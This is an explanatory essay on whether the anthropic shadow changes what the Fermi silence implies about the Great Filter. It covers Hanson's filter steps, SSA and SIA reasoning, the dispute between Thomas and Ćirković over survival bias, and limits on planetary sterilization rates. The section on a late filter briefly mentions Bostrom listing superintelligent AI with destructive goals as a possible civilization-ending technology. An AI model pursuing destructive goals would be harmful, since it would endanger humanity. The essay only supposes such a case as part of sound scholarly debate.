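# Does the anthropic shadow change what the Fermi silence says about the Great Filter?

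## What does the Fermi silence imply, and where could a selection effect enter?

The Fermi silence is the absence of any observed sign of extraterrestrial civilizations. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. We have found no alien visitors or radio signals, and astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see quite well without supposing that a civilization has altered them. Yet the observable universe contains something like 10^22 stars, many of them with planets and many much older than the Sun. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization visible across space must therefore be very improbable. *The Great Filter*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), gave the combined improbability of these steps its name. Part of the filter may still lie ahead of us, so it matters for our own future as well as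 for the question of aliens.

A separate argument about the past holds that our own survival hides how often planets are sterilized, meaning that an event permanently ends life there or prevents observers from ever arising. If so, sterilizations might account for some of the filter, and our prospects might be better than we would infer from the silence alone. Separating the conditions that must be met before a civilization becomes visible helps show whether the two arguments connect in this way.

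### What the silence limits

Hanson lists nine steps on our best-guess path to colonizing space: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multi-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an "explosion" of colonization. Biologists have plausible accounts of most of the early steps, and none of those steps looks especially hard in these accounts. People who expect technology to keep advancing have a plausible account of the last step. These accounts can't all be right, since together they imply a universe full of visible life, which we don't see. The early filter is the part of the filter before our present stage, and the late filter is the part between our present stage and visible expansion into space. The easier the past steps were, the worse our chances of reaching the last one.

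In symbols, the expected number of visible civilizations other than our own is

λ = N × b × s × l

where N is the number of suitable planets, b the chance that a planet passes the biological steps, s the chance that it escapes sterilization up to our stage, and l the chance that a civilization like ours goes on to become visible. (Only civilizations whose light or spacecraft could have reached us by now count.) The early filter is b × s and the late filter is l. If planets succeed or fail independently, each with the same tiny chance p = b × s × l, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − p)^N, which is very nearly e^(−λ).

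The chance of silence falls quickly as λ grows, from about 90% when λ is 0.1 to 37% when it is 1 and under 1% when it is 5. So the silence is strong evidence against any set of values that makes λ more than a few. Hanson gets the same limit in a technical appendix, where he adds up the expansions that should have reached us by a million years ago and concludes that the expected number is "not much more than one".

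This limit applies to a product, so it leaves open which factor is small. Suppose one star in a hundred has a suitable planet, so that N is 10^20. If b is 10^−20 and both s and l are close to 1, λ is 1 and we have already passed essentially the whole filter. If b and s are each 0.1 and l is 10^−18, λ is also 1, but almost no civilization at our stage gets through the rest of the filter. The chance of silence is 37% in both cases, so observing silence can't distinguish between them.

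Hanson's own illustration falls in between. It has nine hard biological steps, each with an expected time of about thirty billion years, and a one percent chance that we avoid both destroying ourselves and permanently banning colonization. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) work through the arithmetic in *The Great Filter*. Each biological step took about 0.3 billion years on Earth, which makes its chance roughly 1%, and eleven factors of 1% (the nine steps, the suitable star system and the final escape) multiply to 10^−22 per star. In the formula, with no separate allowance for sterilization, this gives b = 10^−18 and l = 10^−2. About a hundred civilizations would then have reached our stage in the whole observable universe, and one would have got further. Hanson suspects that most of the filter is biological, but he uses these numbers, which nobody has measured, to show that such a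 split is possible.

The history of life on Earth can supply only a weak version of the missing measurement of b, as an example from Hanson shows. Suppose you have one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will nearly always fail. In the rare runs where all five open in time, the last three take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. The fifth lock is ten times harder than the fourth, but in successful runs they take about the same time on average. Observers looking back over their own evolution likewise see only a successful run.

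This affects the common argument that life must start easily because it started early on Earth. Wilman and colleagues think the early start could make the origin of life an unlikely candidate for the filter. But the gap between a cool Earth and the first evidence of life may be as long as 0.5 billion years, and Hanson's model predicts about 0.3 billion years for a hard step. So even if the origin of life were very improbable, life would still start about this early on the planets where it arose.

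### Why Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless

Earth's use as evidence is limited by an observation selection effect, a limit on what observers can see that arises because they exist only under certain conditions. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the hypothesis that intelligent life evolves on a significant fraction of suitable planets with the hypothesis that it evolves on one in a million billion. Under either hypothesis, you would find yourself on a planet where intelligent life evolved, provided there are enough planets for it to evolve somewhere.

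Mars is different, because our existence doesn't depend on whether anything ever lived there. If life arose on Mars independently, then it arose twice in one planetary system, and presumably on a great many planets across the Galaxy. That would raise our estimate of b. Since the silence still caps λ, we would have to lower our estimate of another factor, and l is an obvious candidate. So Bostrom hopes that space probes will find only "dead rocks and lifeless sands".

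The more complex the life the probes found, the worse the news would be. If you think most of the filter is equally likely to lie in the origin of life, the later steps up to our stage, or the future, then finding Martian microbes with an independent origin would mostly rule out the first and raise the probability of the third from a third to about half. Finding a fossil vertebrate, which Bostrom calls a crushing blow, would also rule out most of the second. Microbes alone would leave good candidates for the filter in our past, such as the move from simple to complex cells, which took some 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, happened only once.

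The inference depends on life having originated independently on the two planets. If a meteorite carried it from one to the other, Hanson notes, we would know little more than before. Finding life would tell us a lot about b, much more than finding none would. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, calculate that if a telescope survey of about 60 candidate planets found no sign of life, it would show, at 95% confidence, that at most 5% of such planets have detectable life. That limit is still far above 10^−20. Even a strong early filter wouldn't make us safe, as Bostrom says himself, because intelligent life could be both very unlikely to arise and very unlikely to last.

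### What a late filter would have to do

A filter that is mostly ahead of us requires l to be extremely small, which rules out many hazards. If a million civilizations in our Galaxy had reached our stage, a danger that stopped 99.9% of them would still leave a thousand to spread. Bostrom therefore argues that a late filter must plausibly stop virtually every sufficiently advanced civilization. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes probably don't qualify, because some civilizations would escape them by luck. Social collapse doesn't qualify either if the survivors rebuild, because a delay of a few thousand years would make little difference. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that nearly all civilizations eventually discover and that nearly always leads to disaster. Superintelligent AI with destructive goals is one of several examples he lists.

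Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, raises a related objection to nuclear war as an explanation. Many separate civilizations, each with its own local causes, would have to end in the same way. This is a serious objection, but it applies most strongly to a hazard that has to explain the silence by itself. Hanson considers the possibility that only one world in a million at our stage avoids war or ecological ruin, thinks it unlikely, and points out that most of the filter would still need another explanation. Even so, odds that low would make our own prospects very poor.

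A single exception matters so much because a civilization could spread across its galaxy in a small fraction of the time available. Bostrom imagines self-replicating probes that land, mine raw materials, build copies of themselves and send them on. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in it within about two million years, including time for copying. Probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light might take twenty million. Ćirković gives a wider range of one million to a hundred million years, and cites calculations that the Galaxy's median Earth-like planet is about 1.9 billion years older than Earth. A typical head start would be nearly a hundred times longer than Bostrom's twenty million years.

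Some people dispute that anyone would be visible at all. Wilman and colleagues report critics who say that the search has barely begun, and reply that a colonization explosion would have been hard to miss. This counters the critics' point about radio searches, but it assumes that expansion is feasible and that someone would choose it. Haqq-Misra and colleagues list technological, economic, political and biological reasons why expansion might not happen, but accept that any such obstacle must stop every civilization, since one exception would settle the Galaxy. Hanson allows that interstellar travel might be effectively impossible even for very advanced machines. In that case l would be tiny, but we could still have a long future at home, because a late filter keeps civilizations from becoming visible and doesn't have to drive them extinct.

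### Reasoning from the fact that we exist

So far, the selection effect has meant that we shouldn't treat Earth as a random planet. A harder question is whether our existence is itself evidence for some values of b and s over others, and the two standard rules give different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers in the actual world, called your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours possible worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain.

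An example from Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) shows the difference. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it creates one man, with a black beard. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark and everyone knows the set-up. You find yourself in one of the rooms and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed tails.

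Before the lights come on, the probability of tails is 1/2 under SSA, because someone was going to exist either way, and 1/3 under SIA, because the heads world has twice as many observers. You then see that your beard is black, which was certain on tails but had probability 1/2 on heads. This raises the probability of tails to 2/3 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA.

If the white-bearded man is replaced with a rock, SSA gives 1/2 throughout. A rock isn't an observer and can't belong to the reference class, so learning that your beard is black no longer changes the probability. The SSA answer has moved from 2/3 to 1/2 because of what would have been in a room you know you are not in. If the second room would have held a chimpanzee, it is unclear which answer applies, and *Anthropic Bias* leaves such borderline cases open at this stage. SIA gives 1/2 once the lights are on, whether the other room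 would have held a man or a rock.

In the case of the Great Filter, planets take the place of rooms. A universe with high values of b and s contains more observers at our stage than one with low values, and SSA and SIA differ on whether finding ourselves here is a reason to believe we live in the universe with more observers. The late filter is different because we don't need to have passed it to be here.

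The anthropic shadow concerns s. Observers can have only survivable catastrophes in their planet's past, because a sterilization would have left no observers. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates of the catastrophe rate based on that past will therefore be too low.

For s, unlike b, scientists use a physical record of craters, volcanic ash, and chemical traces of nearby stellar explosions. If this record systematically makes Earth's surroundings look safer than they are, s could be much smaller than it appears, and sterilization could make up more of the early filter than the record suggests. Whether this bias exists is disputed. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that we could not have observed a history that ended in our extinction, but denies that this biases estimates from the history we have.

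## Does our survival hide how often catastrophes strike the Earth?

The claim that the record is biased starts from a single event. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, happens in some stretch of the past. Let Q be the probability that our ancestors survive if it does. Observers exist today if there was no eruption, or if there was one and their ancestors came through it. The probability that a surviving population has the eruption in its past is therefore

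PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to an eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have cut the human population to about a thousand 74,000 years ago. They suppose that such an eruption has an even chance of occurring in a million years of human evolution (P = 0.5), and that humans would survive it one time in ten (Q = 0.1). Out of 1,000 planets like this, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and humans would survive on 50 of them. So 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability of 1/2 is 5.5 times as high.

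For rare events the ratio is close to 1/Q, so it is about 10 if one population in ten survives and about 1,000 if one in a thousand does. As Q approaches zero the ratio grows without limit, because every survivor then has an empty record whatever P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that if an event would certainly have killed us, we can't reliably estimate its probability from the historical record.

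One such event is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that particle colliders were very unlikely to trigger it, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues object that we would find the Earth and the Moon intact however dangerous the collisions were. They prefer an estimate by Tegmark and Bostrom that relies on how late the Earth formed.

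### Where the bias should appear

According to Ćirković and colleagues, the shadow affects hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are sufficiently uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. They list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, and extreme solar flares.

They acknowledge that the case for the shadow is stronger for some catastrophes on the list than for others. Astronomers can count stellar explosions in other galaxies, and those counts don't depend on our survival. For impacts, telescope searches for near-Earth objects now matter more than crater counts. The Moon preserves craters much better than the Earth does, but geologists can't date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period about four billion years ago. Supervolcanoes are probably the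 best case for the shadow, since nearly all the evidence about them is on Earth.

As a possible illustration of the bias, the paper plots the sizes of known impact craters against their ages. Large, recent craters are missing. The only clear outlier is Chicxulub, from the impact some 65 million years ago that probably killed the dinosaurs. We can't tell from the plot whether large, recent craters are missing because of a selection effect or just because giant impacts are rare. The shadow would produce such a gap, because a giant impact in the last million years would have prevented us from existing. But if giant impacts happen once in a hundred million years, there is a 99% chance that none happened in the last million, whether or not anyone's existence depended on it.

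### Survival is evidence too

Thomas accepts the figure of 1 in 11 but denies that we should multiply anything by 5.5. Survivors who already know that P is 0.5 should expect a record of 1 in 11, but a geologist knows the record and has to estimate P. So Thomas imagines a long series of generations on Earth, with the same unknown chance P of an eruption before each one. Jack, who lives in one of these generations, knows Q and estimates P by counting the eruptions so far.

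Suppose we follow two groups of a million planets for eleven periods. In each period, a planet has a 1/2 chance of an eruption in the first group and a 1/11 chance in the second. Life survives each eruption with probability 1/10.

| | Eruption chance 1/2 | Eruption chance 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets that still have life | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
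| Surviving planets with exactly one eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |
| Share of surviving planets with exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |

Now suppose you live on one of these planets, and your geologists find one eruption in the eleven periods. Survivors on the dangerous planets are 3.9 times more likely to have this record than survivors on the safer ones, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival was about 280 times more common on the safer planets, so survivors with your record are more likely to be on a safer planet, by about 72 to 1. If you tossed a coin eleven times and got one head, the result would favour a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by the same factor.

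This is the sense in which Thomas says that two effects cancel. Survival is evidence that the rate is low. Given survival, the record is evidence for a rate higher than the one observed. Together they leave Jack with an estimate close to the observed frequency, provided the record is long. (If it is short, his estimate will depend mostly on what he believed beforehand, as it would with a coin he had tossed only twice.)

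Thomas accuses the defenders of the shadow of base-rate neglect, such as when someone takes a negative medical test as proof of health without asking how likely the disease was before the test. Here they neglect the low estimate that Jack should already have reached from the fact of survival.

The same cancellation appears in a formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of N possible disasters. If each happens with probability α and kills everyone with probability β, the chance of surviving with k disasters in your past is

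C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N disasters happened. Only the last factor contains β, and it doesn't contain α. With the uniform prior that the paper uses, once you know k, the deadliness of the disasters makes no difference to your estimate of α.

If Q is zero, Jack is bound to find no eruptions. Thomas compares this to seeing a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row, which should make you confident that the chance of heads is close to zero. The observed frequency of zero will probably be an underestimate, but only because a chance can't be lower than zero. On this view, the long survival of the Earth and the Moon is evidence against frequent vacuum decay after all.

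### Does it matter that we couldn't have seen anything else?

Our survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because it is more likely if they are. Many people feel that it can't count as evidence if we were bound to observe it, and that is close to the truth in some cases. If Sarah's net has six-inch holes, she learns little about the smaller fish in a pond from catching only fish longer than six inches. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. As Thomas points out, she couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, yet she should draw different conclusions. Our survival is like the large holes in the designed net, which are more likely if the pond has no small fish.

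Thomas adds a Martian called Jill, whose planet has its own series of generations and no risk of extinction. Jill lives at the same time as Jack and learns everything he knows about eruptions on Earth. She could have found the Earth dead, so she can treat its survival as evidence of a low eruption rate. Jack and Jill both know that they both exist, and each knows "I am Jack or Jill". Jack then only has to learn that he is Jack. This could change his estimate only if he were more likely to be Jack at some eruption rates than at others. But whatever the rate, the shared evidence leaves the same two possibilities, and Thomas sees no reason to favour either. If the shadow were real, Jack and Jill could agree on every fact about the Earth's history and still have to disagree about the chance of the next eruption.

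I find one step in this argument less secure than the rest.

In her own estimate, Jill has to treat eruptions like coin tosses, even though a fatal eruption changes how many people ever live, and the number of people matters under SSA. Thomas expects disagreement here, and answers that in normal situations we should match our degrees of belief to the known chances, whatever this implies for someone who has no idea who or where they are.

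Toby Crisford had reached a similar conclusion earlier, with an example in which nobody dies. Suppose that a catastrophe sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green and has no other effect. People who still see a blue sky after a million years will, on average, have fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. Yet they shouldn't raise their estimate of the rate to compensate, because once they have counted the catastrophes, the colour of the sky is no further evidence about it. A defender of the anthropic shadow has to explain why existing is different from seeing a blue sky.

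One answer is that people could live under a green sky, but nobody can observe their own absence. Jonas Moss argued on these grounds that we should take survival as given from the outset. This is like having someone discard every world with a green sky before showing us one of the rest. We really would learn nothing from the blue sky then.

Crisford replied with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If your survival is no evidence about which gun you picked, you should be equally happy to keep it or switch for a second round. But players who plan to keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who plan to switch survive about once in 1,000. Moss conceded that it looked incoherent to take survival for granted when working out which gun you have but not when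 deciding whether to switch, and later withdrew the argument. Crisford adds that many people treat the fact that the constants of physics suit life as evidence for a multiverse, which it couldn't be if existence were never surprising.

Will Howard raised a related objection in an online discussion of Thomas's paper, but withdrew it after simulating the game it was based on. In the game, a player draws balls from a jar and loses as soon as a red one comes out. After many rounds, the player can either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% risk of losing. Anyone who gets this far has seen no red balls, so a player who updates in the ordinary way will always draw again, even if red is common. Howard thought this showed that survivors should distrust their evidence. But most players who last that long have jars in which red is rare, and ordinary updating already takes this into account.

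### A reference class that would restore the shadow

Crisford found a way to derive the anthropic shadow, but it requires two assumptions. The first is that there are many inhabited planets, so that some observers reach our stage even if catastrophes are common. The second is that the reference class contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history as us.

Suppose that either every planet in the universe has an eruption chance of 1/2 or every planet has a chance of 1/11. Under SSA with the restricted class, you are a random draw from the survivors, however few there are, so only the percentages in the last row of the eruption table matter. One eruption in eleven periods then favours the dangerous universe by 3.9 to 1, which is the full effect of the shadow. The effect disappears again if one universe contains both kinds of planet in equal numbers, because a random survivor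 with your record is then 72 times as likely to be on a safer planet as on a dangerous one. The defence therefore works best for hazards whose rate is the same everywhere, such as vacuum decay, and much less well for volcanic eruptions, whose rate could differ from planet to planet.

A broader reference class removes most of the effect. Trammell and Lukas Finnveden, two participants in the discussion of Thomas's paper, worked through a small example. The world lasts at most two periods, with one observer in each. The chance that an eruption ends the world after the first period is either 1/2 or 1/10, and you begin by thinking these equally likely. You find yourself in the second period.

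On a single planet, SSA gives a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 that you would be the second observer if the risk is high, and 9/10 × 1/2 = 9/20 if it is low. The probability that the risk is high therefore falls from 1/2 to 5/14, or about 0.357. SIA also gives 5/14, because it weights each hypothesis by the expected number of observers in your position, which is 1/2 if the risk is high and 9/10 if it is low. A full anthropic shadow would leave the probability at 1/2.

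Finnveden then added a second planet with the same risk. Under SIA, the probability of the high risk is still 0.357. Under SSA, your chance of being the second observer on your planet is 1/4 if both planets survive, since there are then four observers, and 1/3 if only yours does. Weighting each chance by the probability of its case and adding the results gives 0.146 if the risk is high and 0.233 if it is low, so the probability of the high risk is about 0.385. Adding more planets raises this probability, but never above about 0.413.

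Trammell traces the gap to the doomsday argument, which holds that finding yourself early among all the people who will ever live is evidence that few will come after you. Under SSA, observers in the first period therefore expect a higher risk, even before they have any evidence from survival. For example, if the risk is either 1/2 or zero, an observer in the first period on a single planet gives the high risk a probability of 3/5 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA. In the second period both probabilities fall to 1/3, because the total number of observers is now certain. If there is a second planet whose fate is unknown, some of the doomsday effect remains. Survival still lowers the estimate under both rules, much as a run of dry days lowers your estimate of how often it rains. Finnveden found this explanation persuasive.

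Crisford's restricted class would keep the probability at 1/2, but it is hard to say which observers belong in it. "The same point in history" could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants developed language. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom says that anthropic conclusions deserve scientific respect when they don't depend too much on the choice of reference class. Crisford also appeals to this test, which Bostrom uses against the doomsday argument, but the shadow does no better on it. Finnveden notes that the 2010 paper, which Bostrom co-wrote, never mentions reference classes.

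Alexey Turchin defends a narrow reference class in which only people who can understand the idea of the anthropic shadow count, and they have existed in significant numbers for only about fifty years. Such people would presumably appear at a similar stage on other planets, so this class is close to the one that the shadow argument requires.

Turchin also replies to the objection that we are more likely to find ourselves in a safe world because safe worlds have more observers. He suggests that safe worlds might be scarce. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and ten others are certain to survive, the survivors will include about 100 dangerous planets and only ten safe ones. Perhaps no habitable planet is free of impacts, since comets may have brought the Earth its water and an impact cleared the way for mammals. These are reasonable grounds for starting with a higher estimate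 of the danger, but they don't show that the record itself is biased, and a good record can outweigh them. In the eruption example, dangerous planets would have to be 72 times as common as safer ones at the start to make the final odds even.

Newer work also gives little support to a narrow reference class. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. In their example, Alice knows only that she was born in Wales and wants to compare the populations of Wales and the United States. Her birthplace favours hypotheses on which the Welsh make up a large share of the two populations combined. If she widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, the formula changes only in that the Welsh share of the total becomes the Welsh share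 of the United Kingdom multiplied by the United Kingdom's share of the total. By this standard, a class for judging how often life survives a catastrophe should probably include observers from both before and after it, but the anthropic shadow's class leaves out the earlier ones. Brewer and colleagues support their claim with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory for later.

We can learn little about s, the chance that a suitable planet escapes sterilization up to our stage, even from an unbiased record of the Earth's hazards. Half the planets in the eruption table are dangerous, but only about one survivor in 280 lives on one of them. Most survivors would therefore be right to think their own planet fairly safe, but wrong to assume that planets in general are. Trammell makes the same distinction: the longer our record of survival, the stronger the evidence that the Earth is friendly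 to life, but we shouldn't conclude from it that other planets are. So s could be small even if the Earth's record is accurate.

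## If planets are often sterilized, does that put the filter behind us?

The Great Filter depends on how often planets in general lose their life, but Earth's history is mainly evidence about Earth. Observers always find themselves on a planet that produced intelligent life, so Bostrom suggests treating Earth as something like a random draw from such planets rather than from all planets.

An invented example shows how much these two groups can differ. Suppose 1% of planets are completely safe, and each of the others has a one in a million chance of keeping its life for the four billion years that observers take to evolve. Out of a million planets, about 10,000 safe ones and one dangerous one would keep their life. Observers on any of them could be 99.99% sure that their planet was safe, even though 99% of all planets had lost their life.

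The writer Scott Alexander pointed out that most planets can't support life, perhaps because they orbit too close to their star, and that we would be wrong to infer from the Earth that most can. He asked why, if a selection effect makes us overestimate how common good conditions are, it wouldn't also make us underestimate how common disasters are. Trammell answered, in the discussion of Thomas's paper, that the two cases are alike, since our survival is evidence about both the Earth's atmosphere and its eruptions, but not about those of other planets.

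In the invented example, the chance s of escaping sterilization is about 1%. Making the dangerous planets more dangerous would hardly lower s, because nearly all survivors are on safe planets. For sterilization to filter out all but one planet in a million, at most one in a million could be safe.

### Is the Earth's history of catastrophes unusual?

Supporters of the Rare Earth hypothesis, which Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee set out in a book in 2000, think complex life needs an unlikely combination of conditions. One is a rate of catastrophes low enough for complex life to survive but high enough to make room for new kinds of animal. On this view, most planets have too many catastrophes or too few, which would make the early filter stronger.

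Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the Earth's record can't support this conclusion. A much smaller impact than Chicxulub might have left the dinosaurs dominant, and a much larger one might have killed our ancestors. Humans were therefore bound to find an impact of roughly the right size in their past. But a different impact would not necessarily have left the Earth without observers for good. Other observers might have evolved, perhaps at another time, and their past too would have contained the catastrophes they needed.

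He argues that we have to look at other planetary systems to learn what is typical. Tau Ceti, a nearby Sun-like star, seems to have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun does, although it is probably about twice as old. Any Earth-like planet there has probably suffered much heavier bombardment than ours.

Ćirković also uses the Toba eruption to argue that we underestimate the Earth's own risks. That argument fails if survival and the geological record cancel out, as Thomas says, but his point about other planets doesn't depend on it. He accepts that catastrophes could be so frequent elsewhere that very few planets escape them. This would be an early filter, but we can't learn from the Earth's past whether it exists.

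### Why a constant danger is mostly behind us

Now suppose that no planet is safe and all face the same constant risk of sterilization. If the average wait for a sterilization is τ, a planet survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). For one planet in a million to survive four billion years, τ must be about 290 million years. The table gives the risk that the same hazard would pose to a civilization spreading across the Galaxy, which might take one to twenty million years. These are illustrative calculations, not published estimates of the danger.

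| Planets that survive 4 billion years | Average wait for a sterilization | Risk in 1 million years | Risk in 20 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2.5 billion years | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | 290 million years | 0.3% | 7% |
| 1 in 10^21 | 83 million years | 1.2% | 21% |

Even in the last row, where sterilization stops all but one planet in 10^21, a civilization that has reached our stage has a 79% chance of surviving the next twenty million years. Twenty million years is 1/200 of four billion, so the chance of surviving the shorter period is the 200th root of the chance of surviving the longer one. Frequent natural sterilization is therefore a strong early filter but a weak late one. A constant hazard that stopped all but one civilization in a million during a twenty-million-year expansion would let only one planet in 10^1200 reach our stage.

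For hazards that strike one planet at a time, the last column probably overstates the danger, since a civilization with colonies could survive the loss of its home planet. But if sterilizing events came every 290 million years on average, a civilization that could never leave home would have only a 3% chance of lasting another billion years.

Turchin, who believes that the anthropic shadow is real, also finds that our natural life expectancy falls only slowly the luckier our past survival was. If half of all planets lost their life every 100 million years, about one in 35 trillion would have kept it for as long as the Earth has existed. If half lost it every ten million years, about one in 10^135 would have. At that rate, we would still have a 50% chance of surviving another ten million years.

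One reader of Turchin's work objected that such extreme luck is far more than is needed to explain the silence. The explanation requires about 21 orders of magnitude of improbability in total, across sterilization and every other difficult step. If the origin of life is already very unlikely, there is less reason to suppose that catastrophes destroyed most of the planets where it succeeded. With 10^21 suitable planets, survival odds of one in 10^21 would leave one expected survivor even if intelligent life would otherwise arise on all of them. At odds of one in 10^135, we would expect no survivors in the observable universe.

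This isn't a strict limit, because the whole universe may be vastly larger than the part we can observe, in which case someone would survive somewhere. But the silence gives us no reason to assume the extra improbability. A moderate rate of sterilization is easier to accommodate. If there are 10^20 suitable planets and one in a million escapes sterilization, the biological steps and the late filter need to account for only the remaining factor of about 10^14. That would weaken the case for a late filter, though it wouldn't rule one out.

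### How often could sterilization happen?

The best-known attempt to put an upper limit on the sterilization rate without relying on our survival uses the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) combines a model of how many habitable planets formed at each time with the assumption that something destroys regions of space at a constant rate. If that rate is high, few regions last long enough to produce late planets, so most observers live on planets that formed early.

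In symbols, if f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, the formation dates that observers find are distributed in proportion to

f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

The time that observers take to evolve doesn't affect the result, because it lowers the chance of survival by the same factor for early and late planets. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore rule out such values at 95% confidence, and values below 1.1 billion years at 99.9%.

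The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this can't work for most hazards. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so planets that form early and late have the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* argues that the date tells us only about hazards that would also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay is one, because it would permanently change the region where the planet would have formed.

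In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version, and they need the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. For hazards that would turn planets into black holes or strange matter, they note that the other planets are still there and that very old stars survive. For impacts and stellar explosions, they rely on direct measurements.

Thomas thinks the limit for vacuum decay should be stricter. Tegmark and Bostrom take it as given that observers evolved, and ask only what the Earth's late formation adds. But our region of space has also lasted 13.7 billion years. If the average wait for decay were 4.5 billion years, the chance of lasting that long would be only about 5%, so the 95% lower limit on the average wait rises from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow would not count our region's survival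 as evidence, but could still accept the weaker limit.

Either limit rules out vacuum decay as the Great Filter, which has to stop all but about one planet in 10^20. At one event per 2.5 billion years, about a fifth of planets would survive for four billion years, and at one per 4.5 billion years about two fifths would. Even if we count from the Big Bang, about one region in 240 would survive to the present at the higher rate.

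In *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) calculated that an event would have to boil an Earth-like planet's oceans to kill everything on it, including tardigrades, tiny animals that survive extreme heat and radiation. A supernova could do this only from within 0.04 parsecs, about a thirtieth of the distance to the nearest star. An asteroid would need a mass of at least 1.7 × 10^18 kilograms, which only 19 known asteroids and a few dwarf planets have. They estimated the chance of such an impact at no more than about one in 100,000 per billion years. Even close to the centre of the Galaxy, where stars are most crowded, supernovae would sterilize only about 1% of planets per billion years.

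These estimates don't depend on the Earth's survival, but they assume that other planetary systems have asteroids much like ours, which Tau Ceti gives some reason to doubt. They also leave out most indirect effects. For example, an impact might set off a runaway greenhouse, in which water vapor traps heat and causes more water to evaporate. Sloan and colleagues think this could lower the energy needed for sterilization about a hundredfold, but that sterilizing impacts of this kind would still be very rare. A planet on which only tardigrades survived might also never produce observers, which would count as sterilization for the filter.

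Planets can also lose their life to causes on the planet itself, such as supervolcanoes and climate failure. Telescope surveys don't measure how often either happens on a typical inhabited planet, and we can't infer it from the Earth's formation date. The Sun has brightened by about 30% over the history of life, which would have made the Earth too hot if nothing had compensated, and a planet could also freeze over in as little as a million years.

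In *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (2020), Tyrrell gave thousands of simulated planets random climate feedbacks, which amplify or dampen changes in temperature, and tested whether each stayed habitable for three billion years. According to the science magazine Eos, a planet that succeeded in one run had only a 39% chance of succeeding in the next. Planets that have succeeded once are better than average at staying habitable, so the chance for planets in general must be lower than 39%. How much lower depends on real planets' feedbacks, which nobody has measured. Climate failure could therefore be a substantial part of the early filter, though nothing in these results suggests that a planet's chance of avoiding it is close to one in 10^20.

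### Did gamma-ray bursts hold everyone back?

All these limits assume a roughly constant rate, but a hazard that used to be much more frequent could have been a strong filter in the past and be a weak one now. Annis proposed in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999) that gamma-ray bursts were such a hazard. These are brief, extremely bright flashes of radiation, which astronomers attribute to collapsing massive stars and colliding neutron stars. Annis assumed that each burst kills most land life throughout its galaxy, and estimated that bursts in our Galaxy were about three million years apart ten billion years ago but are now about 220 million years apart.

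Intelligence takes perhaps 200 million years to evolve on land. When bursts were frequent, each one would have restarted this process before it could finish. Now that the gaps between bursts are long enough, intelligent life should be appearing on many planets at about the same time. Annis expects it to fill the Galaxy within another 100 million years. He thinks bursts are unlikely to kill an advanced civilization, so they would add almost nothing to the late filter. Ćirković concludes in *Cosmic Irony* (2003) that Earths "might be rare in time, not in space".

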